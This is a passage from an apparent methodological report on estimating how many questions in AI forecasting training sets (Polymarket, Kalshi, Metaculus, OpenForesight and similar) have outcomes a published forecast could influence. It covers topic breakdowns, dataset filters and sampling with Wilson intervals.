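| Will bitcoin's price be higher in five minutes? | A market | Cannot tell | Cannot tell | It depends on when the forecast appears |
| Will the US attack Venezuela by a given date? | An institution | No | Yes | The target can prepare or concede, and planners can wait |
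| Who will be Ukraine's next prime minister? | An institution | No | Yes | Politicians can rally behind a favourite or against one |
| Will Trump say "Ukraine" at least 20 times beside Macron? | One person | No | Yes | A few more mentions cost him nothing |
| Will George Santos attend the State of the Union? | One person | No | Yes | He can decide on the day |
| Will I go to the gym today? | One person | Yes, if the asker is a client | Yes | The asker reads the answer |
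| Will someone find a body in a trash can on one block of Omira Street, Detroit, in early November 2024? | Whoever looks | No | Yes | A reader can go and look |
| Will AI win at least a bronze medal at the International Math Olympiad by the end of 2025? | A few AI companies | No | Cannot tell | The companies had strong reasons to try anyway |

A forecast can influence the outcome of the gym question even if only the asker reads it. Someone who sees "15%" may go out of spite or take it as permission to stay home, and both reactions count as influence.

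The Trump question is labeled influenceable because it resolves on an exact count of mentions. A speaker who wants to surprise the gamblers can stop at 19 mentions when the forecast is 90% and keep going when it is 10%. He may well not care, but the question counts as influenceable if the probability of the outcome would differ by more than one percentage point between the two forecasts, and he and the reporters in the room can all read the forecast.

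Ukraine's parliament appoints the prime minister on the president's nomination, so a small number of people decide. A question about who will be appointed has many possible answers, while the definition of influence size covers yes/no questions. A labeller can split the question into one yes/no question per candidate and use the largest influence size among them. A forecast that names an early favourite can lead undecided people to support that candidate and rivals to oppose them. Either response could change a candidate's chance by a percentage point.

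The Venezuela label is less certain. A government planning an attack has better information than any forecaster, and the Collective found the strongest signs of insider betting on military questions, where longshot bets won 51.8% of the time. In June 2025, eight accounts made $1.8 million on markets about the timing of the US strike on Iran. If they had inside information, their profits came from that information rather than from influencing the strike. But the strike relied on decoys and surprise, so a trusted public forecast of 90% might have led Iran to disperse what the bombers were targeting, or led the planners to wait. Something similar could be true of Venezuela.

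The narrower a question's time window, the less influence it takes to move the event outside it. A one-day delay changes the answer to "Will it happen on Saturday?" but usually not to "Will it happen this month?" In the Collective's sample of 56 markets on Israeli attacks on Yemen in September 2025, 34 were about a specific day.

Paleka and colleagues quote the Detroit question, which a language model wrote from a news report, as an example of a question that nobody would have asked before the event. The event in the question is the finding of the body, which a forecast could influence even though it would be unlikely to prevent or cause the crime. If a trusted site had published a forecast of 95% for that block, somebody would have lifted the lids and found in time a body that might otherwise have lain there until December.

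The bitcoin and Olympiad questions are both coded "cannot tell", but for different reasons, which a codebook should keep separate. The direction of a five-minute price move is close to random, and when the price is near its starting level, modest buying can decide the result. If a trusted forecast of 90% for "higher" appears two minutes into the window, traders buy and the price rises. If it appears a minute before the window opens, traders buy at once and the starting price already includes the rise, so the forecast is a poor guide to the direction from there. Knowing when the forecast was published would settle most of the uncertainty about the bitcoin question.

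Timestamps can't show whether the Olympiad question was influenceable. People had been betting and explaining their reasoning on the site Manifold since May 2023, so the AI companies could certainly have seen the odds. But even the people involved might not know their motives well enough to say whether a low forecast would have made a company try harder or give up on a costly attempt.

An auditor should keep the questions that labellers cannot classify and report the share as a range. If labellers mark 60 of 200 questions as influenceable, 120 as not and 20 as "cannot tell", the share lies between 30% and 40%. Dropping the 20 would give 33.3%, which would be right only if the doubtful questions were influenceable about as often as the others. That is unlikely, because labellers almost never mark questions that clearly can't be influenced, such as those about the weather, as "cannot tell".

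## What Metaculus, Polymarket and Kalshi questions are about

Running the decision tree on all of the platforms' hundreds of thousands of questions would be slow. Counting topics is much faster, because researchers have already sorted most of the questions under headings such as sports, weather and politics. But their counts differ. Politics makes up about 2% of Polymarket in one count and 63% of a dataset drawn from Polymarket in another, and both figures can be right.

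### Kalshi to the end of 2025

Le (2026), in *Decomposing Crowd Wisdom*, sorted 210,608 Kalshi markets into six topics using Kalshi's event codes. Each market is a single yes/no question, and the data run to 31 December 2025.

| Topic | Markets | Share of markets | Contracts traded | Share of contracts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crypto | 76,181 | 36.2% | 0.74 billion | 4.4% |
| Sports | 55,637 | 26.4% | 12.7 billion | 75.6% |
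| Finance | 38,058 | 18.1% | 0.68 billion | 4.0% |
| Weather | 26,911 | 12.8% | 0.28 billion | 1.7% |
| Entertainment | 7,212 | 3.4% | 0.17 billion | 1.0% |
| Politics | 6,609 | 3.1% | 2.2 billion | 13.3% |

Politics has the fewest markets of any topic on Kalshi but the second most contracts traded. The median political market had 127 trades, compared with 47 for Kalshi as a whole. Crypto, by contrast, has a great many questions about prices and few trades on each. Contract counts don't measure the amount of money traded, because a contract bought at 3 cents counts as much as one bought at 90 cents.

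These headings don't group questions by who decides the outcome. Le puts interest rates under finance, so a decision by the Federal Reserve's committee is in the same group as the closing level of a stock index. There is also no heading for contracts about which words someone will say, although Kalshi has a category for them.

### Six counts of Polymarket

The Anti-Corruption Data Collective's 22,185 political markets were among the 435,672 markets that had settled by mid-March 2026. They drew $19.7 billion of the $54.4 billion wagered, or 36%. The Collective reports the political share of markets as 4%, but 22,185 out of 435,672 is 5.1%. It may have used a different total to calculate the 4%. Dividing $54.4 billion by the Collective's average volume per market, $108,866, gives about 500,000 markets, and 22,185 is 4.4% of that.

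Other researchers got different totals. *The Favorite–Longshot Bias in Prediction Markets* (Cardozo and Rivero-Wildemauwe, 2026) counted every market with at least one trade. *Polymarket-v1 Database* (Qin and Yang, 2026) archived the trades on Polymarket's first-generation exchange, but sorted only its standard yes/no markets by topic. *Information Leakage at Population Scale* (Nechepurenko, 2026) used keywords to find markets where people might plausibly trade on inside information, which is not the same category as politics. Le also sorted Polymarket's markets by matching patterns in their titles, and 42.5% of them ended up under "Other".

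| Count | Up to | Unit | Total | Political | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Le | December 2025 | Resolved markets | about 218,000 | 14,389 | 6.6% |
| Collective | mid-March 2026 | Settled markets | 435,672 | 22,185 | 5.1% |
| Cardozo and Rivero-Wildemauwe | late March 2026 | Markets with a trade | 614,883 | 29,926 | 4.9% |
| Cardozo and Rivero-Wildemauwe | late March 2026 | Events with a trade | 255,427 | 7,248 | 2.8% |
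| Qin and Yang | late April 2026 | Standard yes/no markets | 1,011,095 | 21,700 | 2.1% |
| Nechepurenko | late April 2026 | All markets | 911,237 | 139,813 "insider-relevant" | 15.3% |

The sixth count comes from *Unlocking the Forecasting Economy* (Jia, Zhou and colleagues, 2026), which used Polymarket's own tags and found 357,359 markets on sports, 243,242 on crypto, 46,883 on politics, 22,152 on games and 20,330 on science. Politics makes up 6.8% of the total for these five topics. The paper also reports 3.29 million market records up to 1 September 2026, but the topic counts seem to come from an older snapshot, since the discussion beside them follows Polymarket's growth only to February. Dividing the politics count by 3.29 million would therefore give a share that is far too low.

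The counts disagree partly because they were made at different dates. Polymarket has grown very quickly, mostly in sports and crypto. By the Collective's figures, the number of new crypto markets rose about a hundredfold in 2025, while new political markets somewhat more than doubled. A later count will therefore give politics a lower share even if there are more political markets than ever.

Topic counts also depend on which markets are included. Qin and Yang's topic table leaves out about 285,000 markets, including the linked markets that Polymarket uses for races with several candidates. This is probably part of the reason their political count is lower than the Collective's despite the later date.

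Topic shares also depend on the procedure used to assign topics. The Collective treats central-bank decisions, which drew $2.65 billion, as political. If it had filed them under finance, as Le does on Kalshi, politics would have 31% of the money instead of 36%. Sorting by keyword can change the results even more. Nechepurenko's 139,813 markets include 71,588 on "regulatory decisions", more than three times the Collective's count of all political markets. The keywords may match too broadly. They also miss some relevant markets, because *ForesightFlow* (2026), which defines the categories, excludes election outcomes from the military and geopolitical one. An auditor who used the 15.3% as an estimate of the share of influenceable questions would include many questions about regulatory paperwork and leave out close elections.

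The Collective's money total is about twice that of Cardozo and Rivero-Wildemauwe for nearly the same period, at $54.4 billion against $24.6 billion. Duplicate trade records probably explain the difference. Qin and Yang found that two of Polymarket's own routing addresses appear in about half of the records, and that dropping those records cuts their total from $60.9 billion to $28.6 billion. The duplicates affect topic shares less, as long as they are spread evenly across topics.

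### Markets, events and money

Polymarket groups related markets under an event. Cardozo and Rivero-Wildemauwe report all three units for the same trades, so the differences between the columns below owe nothing to dates or classifiers. (The money column leaves out a small amount of suspicious trading.)

| Topic | Share of markets | Share of events | Share of money |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sports | 52.2% | 25.1% | 36.8% |
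| Crypto | 33.6% | 67.5% | 25.2% |
| Politics | 4.9% | 2.8% | 28.5% |
| Weather | 3.2% | 1.0% | 0.7% |
| Finance | 2.8% | 2.2% | 3.4% |
| Culture | 2.6% | 1.0% | 4.3% |
| Tech | 0.7% | 0.4% | 1.1% |

A weather event usually has seven markets, presumably one for each temperature range, while a crypto event usually has one. Political events average about four markets, but half have only one, and the largest has 70.

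Whether a study counts by market or by event can reverse its finding. Cardozo and Rivero-Wildemauwe found that bets priced below 10 cents lose 6.3% when every market counts equally, but the same bets gain 4.1% when every event counts equally.

The share of influenceable questions could also depend on whether markets or events are counted. Polymarket listed a separate market for each candidate in the 2024 US presidential election. Jia and colleagues give prices for five of them on 17 October 2024: about 62 cents for Donald Trump, 38 for Kamala Harris and a tenth of a cent each for Joe Biden, Nikki Haley and Robert F. Kennedy Jr. A published forecast might have shifted the first two by a percentage point, but hardly any forecast could have done that for the other three. Two of the five markets are therefore influenceable, but if the election is counted as a single event, the share is one out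 of one.

The natural unit for a training set is the question, because the model earns a reward on each one. An auditor should still record the event each question belongs to. Twenty markets on the words in one speech require one judgement about one speaker, so a labeller who gets it wrong will mislabel all twenty.

### Metaculus

Metaculus has no trading, so its questions can't be weighted by the money staked on them, and the sets of questions are much smaller. Paleka and colleagues reprint a 2024 table from ForecastBench, a benchmark for AI forecasters, that includes 722 Metaculus questions. The largest categories were science and technology with 172 (24%), politics and governance with 128 (18%), and security and defence with 109 (15%). The table also includes 914 Polymarket questions, 468 of them about sports.

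*Aligning LLMs with Human Uncertainty* (Dai, Teehan and colleagues, 2026) gives a newer, larger and quite different breakdown. It covers 4,229 yes/no Metaculus questions that had resolved by January 2026, sorted by a language model. Politics and governance had 1,693 questions (40%), economics and business 899 (21%), security and defence 391 (9%), and science and technology only 304 (7%). Although the breakdown is newer, most of the questions (3,264) resolved before April 2025.

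The topics of Metaculus questions may not have changed that much. ForecastBench tests models on questions that are still open, while Dai and colleagues used only resolved ones. A question about a technology in 2040 stays open for years, while a question about next month's vote resolves soon, so long-term questions make up a larger share of open questions than of resolved ones.

Questions in the AI tournaments are more often about politics. *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs* (2026) used a language model to sort the 113 yes/no questions from Metaculus's bot tournament in the second quarter of 2025 by topic. It put 35 under domestic politics and 29 under geopolitics and conflict, together 57%. Most of the questions ran for one to eight weeks. *Evaluating LLMs on Real-World Forecasting Against Expert Forecasters* (2025) reports that 112 of 334 questions were political. Among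 the questions that top Metaculus forecasters had answered, 65 were political and 32 economic. No topic breakdown of the 2026 tournaments seems to be public yet.

### A first estimate from topics

An auditor might take the general public as the audience and count only politics and entertainment as influenceable topics. On Kalshi, these two topics make up 13,821 markets (6.6%) and about 14% of the contracts. On Polymarket, politics and culture make up 7.4% of the markets, 3.8% of the events and 33% of the money. On Metaculus, politics, security and the arts make up 52% of the questions that Dai and colleagues collected.

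These figures are neither an upper nor a lower bound on the share of influenceable questions. Many political questions have outcomes that a forecast can't influence, such as those about the three hopeless candidates in 2024. One question in the bot tournament was whether a state of emergency would be in effect in Samoa on 30 April 2025. The Samoan government decides that, but it is very unlikely to consult a forecasting site first.

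Influenceable questions also appear in categories where readers might not expect them. Finance includes questions about interest-rate decisions, and business may include contracts on what an executive will say on an earnings call. Crypto includes questions about price changes over five minutes, many of which labellers would mark "cannot tell".

Some invented rates show how much this matters. Let 60% of Kalshi's political and entertainment markets be influenceable, and none of the others. The share is then 3.9% by market and 8.5% by contract. Now let one in ten of the finance and crypto markets be influenceable too:

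$$\frac{0.6 \times 13{,}821 + 0.1 \times 114{,}239}{210{,}608} \approx 9.4\%$$

The share of influenceable questions has more than doubled when each market counts equally, and over half of it now comes from topics that the first estimate treated as safe. There are about eight times as many finance and crypto markets as political and entertainment ones, so their low rate adds more to the share than the high rate in politics. When markets are weighted by contracts traded, the share rises only from 8.5% to 9.3%, because few people trade the price markets. An auditor who wants a count by question should therefore spend a good part of the labelling effort on price questions.

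### How selection changes the mix

Developers rarely train on a whole platform. They filter, and every filter shifts the topics.

Keeping one question per event would cut the share of sports on Polymarket from 52% to 25%, raise crypto from 34% to 67%, and cut politics from 4.9% to 2.8%. It would also change which political questions remain. For example, a developer who picks one of the five candidates in the 2024 race at random has a three in five chance of picking one with no realistic chance of winning.

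The Collective found a median trading volume of $5,817 for all Polymarket markets and $26,521 for political ones. Requiring a minimum volume of $5,817 would therefore remove half of all markets but well under half of the political ones, so the political share would rise. In Nechepurenko's figures, however, the share of "insider-relevant" markets is lower among heavily traded markets. They make up 14.7% of all resolved markets but 11.3% of those with at least $50,000 in volume. The two results are consistent if elections, which his military and geopolitical category excludes, account for much of the heavy trading.

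A minimum trading volume tends to exclude political questions whose outcome one person could change by saying a word. Markets on whether a politician will say or post a given word are 36% of the Collective's political markets but 1% of their trading volume, while elections are 23% of the markets and 54% of the volume.

Using only resolved questions slightly lowers the political share. According to Cardozo and Rivero-Wildemauwe, markets holding 98% of the money in Polymarket's crypto and weather topics had resolved by late March 2026, compared with 91% in politics. They also point out that purchases made near the end of the data are included only if the market resolved quickly.

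Questions that can resolve at any time introduce a subtler bias. Hoga and Lehmann (2026), in *Time preference effects in forecasting*, separate events with a scheduled date, such as the release of next quarter's growth figure, from those that can happen at any time, such as a war. A question about whether a war will start before 2036 can resolve early only as a yes. Paleka and colleagues found that at least 3.8% of one well-known test set consisted of questions that had resolved early in this way. If a published warning prevents an attack, the question stays open until its deadline and never enters a dataset of resolved questions, but if a forecast helps to bring an attack about, the question resolves early and is included. Filtering for resolved questions may therefore favour self-fulfilling cases over self-defeating ones.

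Dai and colleagues removed sports, crypto and weather from their Polymarket and Kalshi data because these are hard to model. Of the 7,126 Polymarket questions left, 4,470 (63%) were about politics and governance. The language model still labeled 226 of them as sports, so its labels didn't fully match the platform's.

Their Kalshi set has 3,208 questions that resolved after August 2025, one per event, from events with a trading volume above 10,000. Kalshi tags 1,685 of them as financials, 537 as entertainment, 425 as mentions, 236 as politics and 64 as elections. The last four categories make up 39% of the set, compared with 6.6% for politics and entertainment on the whole platform. Removing sports, crypto and weather from Le's table alone would raise the 6.6% to about 27%. The rest of the rise must come from the other filters, the later dates and the different labels. More than one question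 in eight in the set is a mention market, the type that CFTC staff presume to be susceptible to manipulation.

Dai and colleagues also removed a small group of Metaculus questions about what the site's community will predict on another question. These are influenceable almost by definition, because anyone who posts a forecast on the other question helps to determine the answer.

### A training set from October 2026

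Afifi and colleagues describe their training set in enough detail to trace the effect of the filters. Politics makes up 40% of their 2,113 Polymarket questions, about eight times its share of all Polymarket markets. Crypto and finance make up 34%, and the remaining 26% covers weather, AI and technology, and other subjects. Sports, the largest topic on Polymarket by number of markets, isn't among the topics they name.

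Each question needed at least $5,000 in volume, close to the median for all markets and far below the median for political ones. The forecast date had to fall between 7 and 90 days before resolution, which rules out any market open for less than a week, such as those on five-minute price moves or tomorrow's temperature. It probably also removes most markets on which words a politician will use, because a market on a press appearance can seldom open long before the appearance is scheduled.

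Afifi and colleagues also required the market price at the forecast date to be between 10 and 90 cents, because they wanted questions that the crowd had not yet settled. This rule removes questions about landslides and hopeless candidates, the political ones that a forecast is least likely to influence, so it should raise the influenceable share.

But the 10-cent rule also removes questions with narrow time windows, which take less influence to change. In the Collective's sample of markets on Israeli attacks on Yemen, the median price was 4 cents for markets about a specific day and 45 cents for those covering more than a week. At prices like those, the rule would drop at least half of the single-day markets and keep most of the longer ones.

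Applying the invented rates from the Kalshi example, 60% for politics and 10% for crypto and finance, gives about 27% of the training questions as influenceable if somebody published forecasts on them while they were open. Politics would account for 24 of those 27 percentage points, so the labelling effort for this set should go to the roughly 845 political questions, rather than largely to the price markets as on Kalshi as a whole.

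Afifi and colleagues don't divide the political questions further. One question they print is whether Donald Trump would have a diplomatic meeting with Iran by 30 June 2026, with a forecast date of 11 June. A few people on the two sides decide whether to meet. They had 19 days to do so, and they could certainly have read a public forecast. An auditor can't tell from a topic label how many of the other political questions are like this one.

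## What news-generated question sets contain

Polymarket's questions come with topic tags, but sets of questions that a language model writes from news articles often have none, so an auditor has to work out what a set contains from how its developers built it. *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning To Predict the Future* (Chandak, Goel and colleagues, 2025) describes OpenForesight, the best documented of these sets.

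### How OpenForesight turns an article into a question

Chandak and colleagues collected 248,321 English-language articles from June 2023 to April 2025. Of these, 44% came from Forbes, 32% from the Hindustan Times, 12% from the Irish Times, 9% from Deutsche Welle and 3% from CNN. Reuters and the Associated Press had blocked scraping.

A language model (DeepSeek-V3) drafted three questions for each article. Each draft has background, resolution criteria, and an answer of one to three words that the model copies from the article. In the paper's example, the question is who will become Ukraine's prime minister by 17 July 2025, and the answer is Yulia Svyrydenko. The model being trained never sees the article. It gives an answer and a probability $q$ that the answer is right, and a separate model checks whether it matches the answer from the article. A right answer scores $1-(1-q)^2$ plus one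 point, and a wrong one scores $-q^2$.

An open-ended question that asks for a name is harder to split into one yes/no question per candidate when the forecaster can propose someone nobody was discussing. Labellers can't list every possible answer, so they should compare forecasts for the few names an informed reader would take seriously.

### What the filters do to the share

A second model, Llama-4-Maverick, checked and edited the drafts. Chandak and colleagues report how many questions remained after each step but give no breakdown by subject, so the last column below is inferred.

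| Step | Questions left | Dropped at this step | Likely effect on the influenceable share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Draft three questions per article | 744,963 | | |
| Keep only valid questions | 295,274 | 60% | Unclear |
| Keep the best one per article | 157,260 | 47% | Probably up |
| Remove leaked answers | 150,500 | 4% | Very small |
| Remove numeric answers | 62,279 | 59% | Probably up |
| Keep those resolving after 1 January 2024 | 52,183 | 16% | Small |

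Most of the invalid draft questions failed because the article didn't settle the answer beyond doubt. Court verdicts, signed laws and match results easily meet this requirement, but ongoing talks don't. Forecasts could influence some of the outcomes that meet it, such as whether a law passes, but have hardly any influence on others, such as the result of a match that both sides already want to win, so it's hard to guess whether the requirement raises or lowers the share of influenceable questions.

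Where an article had several valid questions, the model picked the one whose answer mattered to the most people. This favours questions about governments and famous people over local ones. It probably raises the share of influenceable questions, because public forecasts about governments and famous people would reach more readers, including the people making the decisions. The effect may be weak, though, because officials' own information is often best on the most important decisions.

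More than 40% of the selected questions gave away the answer. The model rewrote most of these, and this step dropped only 6,760 questions. Dropping them changed the share of influenceable questions by at most about four percentage points, even if all or none of them were influenceable. The rewriting replaces specific details with vague ones, which may make it harder for a labeller to see who decides the outcome.

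Removing questions with numeric answers could have changed the share of influenceable questions far more. This step takes out inflation rates, crime counts, temperatures and closing prices, and leaves names and places. If, hypothetically, forecasts could influence 10% of the 88,221 questions it dropped and 35% of those it kept, the share would rise from 20% to 35%. Some of the dropped questions would have been influenceable, such as how many seats a party wins. The instructions for drafting and checking questions already forbade numeric answers, so it is odd that so many were left to remove. The step may have dropped other kinds of questions too, and an auditor would want to see a sample of the discards.

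The date filter mostly removes questions from the second half of 2023. This gives more weight to 2024, when India, Ireland and the United States held national elections, but it also removes questions about the Indian state elections of late 2023.

### What is left

People's names make up about 45% of the answers and locations 20%. Countries, titles, team names and colours account for a few percent each or less. These percentages imply a total of about 72,000 questions, so they must describe a different version of the set from the final one, which has 52,183. The type of answer is also a poor guide to whether a forecast could influence the outcome. Questions about a new minister, a goalscorer and a murder suspect all have names as answers, but a published forecast could plausibly affect only the choice of minister.

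The closest thing to a topic count is a breakdown by newspaper section of the validation set, 207 questions that Chandak and colleagues generated from July 2025 Guardian articles to guide their design choices. Of these, 67 (32%) came from the sport and football sections, 21 from the US section, 20 from world news and 15 from Australian news. The training set could have a quite different mix of topics, because its largest source of articles, Forbes, covers other subjects.

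The dates are a bigger problem for labelling. Newspapers often report an event long after it happened, and the resolution date in OpenForesight is the earlier of the article's publication date and the date the drafting model proposed. For their test set, Chandak and colleagues had another model search for the true dates, and only 64% of the candidate questions had resolved in the test period. They left the training set uncorrected because of the cost. Some outcomes were therefore probably fixed before the question's stated opening date, and an auditor who trusts the dates may wrongly label those questions as influenceable.

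The final training run also included 2,000 yes/no questions from Metaculus, which an audit of OpenForesight alone would miss.

### News reports what happened

OpenForesight works backwards from an outcome to a question, and Paleka and colleagues describe two ways in which this distorts a dataset. (Two of them, Shashwat Goel and Jonas Geiping, went on to work on OpenForesight.)

News articles report events more than non-events, such as schools closing in Nevada but not schools staying open in Washington, so yes/no questions drawn from them resolve "Yes" too often. Open-ended questions have the same bias in their wording. One of Chandak and colleagues' examples asks which country will face a new 25% US tariff by 30 July 2025, which assumes that some country will. A forecast published beforehand might have affected whether there was any tariff at all, but a labeller assessing this question would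 consider only the forecast's effect on which country was hit. The labelled influence size can therefore be smaller than the influence on the event itself.

The bias in news coverage can also raise the share of influenceable questions. Few articles report that a hopeless candidate lost, so the set should contain few of the long-shot questions that a forecast can't influence.

The wording of news-generated questions can also bias the labeller. Paleka and colleagues trained a small 2021 language model, without access to news, on four-option questions that Dai, Teehan and Ren had generated from articles. It picked the right option up to 80% of the time, against 25% for guessing, so the wording must contain strong clues to the answers. On yes/no questions that people had written for Metaculus, the same kind of model was right only 55% of the time, against 50% for guessing. A labeller who picks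 up the clues in news-generated questions and senses how things turned out will tend to think that nothing could have changed the outcome.

### Questions nobody would have asked

Paleka and colleagues also found that generated questions are often too specific for anyone to have asked in advance, like the one about a body in a Detroit trash can. They estimate that over 90% of the questions in the set by Dai, Teehan and Ren have this problem, though they call the judgement subjective. The estimate doesn't apply to OpenForesight, where the model that drafted the questions was instructed to avoid minor details.

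How this affects the label depends on the question. One of their examples asks whether a recall of apple juice would grow to 133,500 cases across several brands by September 2024. The chance of that exact total was close to zero beforehand, and no forecast could have raised it by a percentage point, so the label for influenceability is "no". Another asks whether a co-worker of a man named Ronald Silver II would describe unsafe working conditions at a news conference in Baltimore. One speaker decides that, as with Trump and the word "Ukraine", so the label is "yes".

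But a developer forecasting live would have asked different questions, so neither forecast would have existed. The codebook should therefore have a separate box for whether anyone could reasonably have asked the question on its opening date, and the auditor can report the share of influenceable questions with and without those that fail this test. Chandak and colleagues did something similar by hand for their test set, rejecting questions that were too local or had known answers and keeping 302 of 1,000, but they did not do this for the training set.

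### Ten printed questions

The next table applies the decision tree to ten questions that Chandak and colleagues print, with the general public as the audience and a threshold of one percentage point. The first five are from the training set. The other five are about events after April 2025, when the training articles stop, so they come from held-out questions.

| Question | Label | Reason |
|---|---|---|
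| Which country will host the COP30 climate summit? | No | The UN had picked Brazil by the end of 2023 |
| In which month of 2025 will Marvel's *Fantastic Four* come out? | No | The studio plans around its own schedule |
| Which US state will first require the Ten Commandments in public classrooms? | Cannot tell | Legislators might race to be first, but it depends how far each bill had got |
| Which African country will host the G20 summit in November 2025? | No | South Africa held the presidency, and the presidency hosts |
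| Which country will receive water from the Lesotho–Botswana scheme? | No | The scheme's name gives the answer |
| Which country will face a new 25% US tariff by 30 July 2025? | Yes | A government that expects a tariff can offer concessions |
| Who will be the Democratic nominee for mayor of New York? | Cannot tell | Yes before the vote on 24 June 2025, no after it |
| Who will wear the yellow jersey after stage eight of the Tour de France? | No | The riders already want it |
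| Which state besides New South Wales will a second surge of rain hit? | No | Nature decides |
| What name will the new pope take? | Cannot tell | One man chose, but the conclave cut him off from the news |

Of the ten questions, one is a "yes", six are "no" and three are "cannot tell". These counts can't be used to estimate the share. Chandak and colleagues chose the training examples for brevity and variety, and most of the others to show where the model improved or failed. Even if one question in a random sample of ten were influenceable, the true share could be anywhere from under 1% to about 45%.

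However, removing questions with numeric answers may raise the share of influenceable questions by less than the invented rates implied. All five training questions have non-numeric answers and concern decisions that people make, but none is clearly influenceable, mostly because the decision had already been made when the question was asked.

### Questions written before the outcome

A developer can avoid much of the distortion by writing the question first and looking up the answer later. Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues (2026) did this in *Future-as-Label* with 5,620 yes/no questions, 5,120 of them for training. They collected news up to a cutoff date and had a language model write questions from that news alone. A different model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, then looked up the answers in later sources, and they discarded any question it couldn't resolve with high confidence. Discarding those questions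 brings back a little of the news bias, because an event that nobody reported is hard to confirm either way.

Turtel and colleagues name politics, economics and corporate actions among the subjects but give no counts. All three involve many human decisions, so the influenceable share could well be higher than on Polymarket, but that is a guess. The training set is small enough that a small team could label all of it by hand instead of guessing. The label would also matter more here than for most resolved-question sets, because Turtel and colleagues, who trained only on settled events, say that feedback loops during deployment are "under active exploration".

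Bosse, Mühlbacher and colleagues (2026), in *Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation*, do report the subjects of their questions. Their set is for testing forecasters, but its methods have spread to training sets. They started from 2,500 texts, mostly news articles, plus 500 revenue forecasts for large American companies. Language-model agents that could search the live web turned these into 14,073 questions, and other agents kept only the clearest. After duplicates were removed, 1,499 remained. The agents wrote the questions in late September and early October 2025, about events due by the end of December, and Bosse and colleagues resolved them in January.

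Regulatory and policy actions were the largest group, at 22.5% of the set, followed by US government and public policy (12.6%), macroeconomics and markets (11.7%), international security (11.2%) and court cases (10.0%). Hurricanes and extreme weather made up 5.6%, and elections only 1.9%. An auditor who looked only at these headings might call most of the set influenceable.

The individual questions suggest otherwise. Many ask whether a large institution will do what it has announced within about three months, and Bosse and colleagues found that these almost always resolve "No" because such institutions move slowly. A public forecast is unlikely to make the European Union act faster. The headings are also imprecise. Measles cases and fentanyl seizures are listed under US government, while the weather group includes a question on whether the US weather agency will explicitly call the hurricane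 season above normal. An official chooses those words, so step 4 of the tree applies even though the question seems to be about nature.

However, they asked the agents for questions on which a good forecast would ideally be between 30% and 70%, and told them to adjust numerical thresholds until the outcome was as uncertain as possible. These instructions should raise the share of influenceable questions, as should the price limits that Afifi and colleagues set on their Polymarket questions.

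Mantic generated its roughly 10,000 training questions with a pipeline that Thinking Machines describes as similar to both of these. All of them ask whether an event will happen before a date. That form excludes questions about tomorrow's temperature or the level of an index. It probably also excludes many questions about election results, since Mantic mentions multiple-choice questions on those as a later project. The remaining questions should mostly be about things people do by a deadline, which someone who reads the forecast may be able to hurry or delay. No breakdown by subject seems to be public, so it isn't possible to say how many of the 10,000 are of this kind.

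### Which sets outsiders can audit, and what is in them

Outsiders can audit OpenForesight and the *Future-as-Label* data because their developers have released them. According to *OpenForecaster*, a post by OpenForesight's developers, their release includes the final prompts with the retrieved news passages, so an auditor can check how open each question looked from the prompt. For Mantic, Thinking Machines points only to the list of test questions. Bosse and colleagues print their prompts and about five example questions per subject, but don't seem to have released the full set.

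An auditor who relies on a secondhand description of a dataset can badly misjudge its share of influenceable questions. Turtel and colleagues report training their 14-billion-parameter model on 110,000 questions, 10,000 from Polymarket and 100,000 generated by Lightning Rod's own system. *FutureWorld* describes all 110,000 as resolved Polymarket events. An auditor who therefore applied Polymarket's topic shares to the whole set would be using the wrong shares for about 91% of it. If forecasts could influence 10% of the Polymarket questions and 30% of the generated ones (both rates invented), the auditor would report 10% when the real share was about 28%.

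Two datasets with the same number of questions can still be different. For a fair comparison with OpenForecaster, Ye and colleagues generated a new set by a similar method and trained on exactly 52,183 questions, the same number as in OpenForesight. But their questions resolved between August 2025 and February 2026, and their articles came from the Hindustan Times, the Irish Times, the Economic Times, Fox News and Mint, with none from Forbes. Conversely, a survey that counts papers could count OpenForesight twice, because it also appears in *Curating the Future*, the retitled 2026 conference version of the same work.

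An auditor can avoid most of this by recording, from the paper that introduced each set, the source of every batch of questions, its size, the dates it covers, and whether the questions were written before or after the outcome. If a dataset mixes sources, the auditor should calculate the share of influenceable questions separately for each batch.

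## Sampling and labelling questions by hand

Topic counts and filter descriptions show an auditor where influenceable questions are likely to be, but to measure their share, people have to read individual questions and apply the codebook. A random sample of a few hundred questions is enough to estimate the share to within a few percentage points, though judging each question is harder than drawing the sample.

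### Drawing the sample

The population to sample from is the questions the model trained on, with each question counted once for each time it was used. The training log is a better source for these counts than the published dataset. If a developer trains once on 9,000 news questions and four times on 1,000 Polymarket questions, Polymarket supplies 10% of the questions but 31% of the uses (4,000 of 13,000). Questions that never produced a reward don't count, such as those FutureWorld discarded because they had no outcome.

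The auditor then merges near-duplicates so that labellers judge each question once, and weights each merged entry by its total number of uses. Two copies with different forecast dates count as duplicates only if nothing happened between those dates that would change the label. For example, "Will the committee cut rates in June?" needs two labels if the developer used it both the day before the vote and the day after.

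Take a training set of 10,000 questions, each used once. The auditor picks 500 at random and labellers find 50 influenceable, so the estimated share is 10%. Another random 500 would have given a slightly different number. The Wilson interval, a standard formula for proportions, shows how different:

$$\frac{\hat p + \frac{z^2}{2n} \pm z\sqrt{\frac{\hat p(1-\hat p)}{n} + \frac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1 + \frac{z^2}{n}}$$

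With $\hat p = 0.1$, $n = 500$ and $z = 1.96$ (the value for 95% confidence), the Wilson interval runs from 7.7% to 12.9%, or roughly 770 to 1,290 of the 10,000 questions. Halving its width takes four times as many labels. The size of the training set hardly matters, and a sample of 500 from a million questions would give almost the same interval.

The simpler textbook formula, $\hat p \pm 1.96\sqrt{\hat p(1-\hat p)/n}$, gives 7.4% to 12.6% here, which is close enough. It is unreliable when labellers find very few influenceable questions, and if they find none it gives an interval of zero width. *Price Dislocations, News Citations, and Epistemic Leverage on Polymarket* (Ibrahim and Zaki, 2026) uses Wilson intervals for this reason when checking how well a language model spots news sentences that quote betting odds. In the smallest group, the model was right on all 13 sentences, and the interval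 still had a lower end of 77%.

### A simple sample or one stratified by topic

In a simple random sample every question has the same chance of selection. The auditor could instead split the set into topics (strata) and decide how many questions to draw from each. This helps when the rate of influenceable questions differs a lot between topics. With invented rates, the 10,000 questions might look like this:

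| Topic | Questions in the set | Labelled | Influenceable | Rate | Adds to the share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Politics | 1,500 | 180 | 90 | 50% | 7.5 points |
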